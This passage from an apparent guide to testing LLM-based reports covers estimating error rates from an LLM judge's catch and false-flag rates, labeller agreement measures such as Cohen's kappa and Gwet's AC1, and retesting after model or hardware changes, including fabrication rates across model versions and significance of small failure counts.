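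The labels also show how the judge behaves. It caught a share $s = 41/81$, or about 51%, of the wrong statements, and flagged a share $f = 9/919$, or about 1%, of the correct ones. If it flags a share $q$ of a later batch, the estimated error rate is

$$\theta = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With 3% flagged, the estimate is $(0.03-0.01)/(0.51-0.01)$, or 4%. The formula works only while $s$ and $f$ stay the same. They probably won't if the writing model changes, because a better model may make errors that are harder to detect, as happened in the tests by Rajput and colleagues. The estimate is also uncertain because of the sample size. Finding 8 errors in 190 unflagged statements is compatible with an error rate of roughly 2% to 8% among all unflagged statements, so the overall error rate could be from about 6% to 12%.

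People make mistakes too. Weng and colleagues had two reviewers label items independently and a third settle their 604 disagreements. For the pump report, the labellers should see the log and the statement but not the judge's verdict, which might influence them.

Measures of agreement can mislead when nearly all the statements are correct. Suppose two people label 100 statements. They both accept 95, both reject 1, and each rejects 2 that the other accepts. They agree on 96% of the statements. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.31, while Gwet's AC1, which is designed for such lopsided data, is 0.96. AC1 is high because the two people agree on most statements, but they agree on only one of the five that either of them rejected. A tester who wants to count invented facts should review those five with the labellers and clarify the instructions. Weng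 and colleagues report both measures because the two can differ this much. For one of their steps, AC1 was 0.94 and kappa was 0.45.

### Testing again after a change

The stub tests check the code, so the developer should run them automatically whenever someone edits the code that reads replies, merges data or displays the report. Changing the model doesn't invalidate an earlier pass, but a new model may produce kinds of reply that the stub never returned, such as a refusal in an unfamiliar format. The developer can save unusual replies from the live system and add them to the stub.

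Test results for a requested boundary no longer hold once the model changes, and a newer version isn't always better. In Roig's larger test of missing facts, the fabrication rate rose from 2.1% for GLM 4.5 to 9.7% for GLM 4.6, and from 38.8% for Llama 3.1 70B to 45.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek's rate fell from 30.4% for V3 to 20.4% for V3.1 in the main test at 128,000 tokens. A change of hardware can also matter. Roig got usable answers from the two Llama 4 models on only one of three types of processor. On the other two, the models produced endless meaningless output.

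A retest should include both old and new questions. The old ones allow a fair comparison with earlier results. In Eliav's study, Gemini Flash's recall with one layout seemed to rise from 90% to 100% when the documents grew from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, but each length had its own questions. The rise disappeared on a fixed set of 20 questions that Eliav repeated at every length. New questions are useful because developers tend to adjust their prompts until the model answers the old ones correctly, and because a published test can end up in a model's training text.

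A small difference in failures between two model versions is weak evidence that one is less reliable. If the old model failed in 0 of 300 trials and the new one in 3, the new model may be worse, but even if the two were equally reliable, all three failures would come from the same version a quarter of the time. When all the failures come from one version, it takes six to reach significance at the usual 5% level. A developer who can't run enough trials to detect a difference that matters could move the rule into code and test it with the stub.
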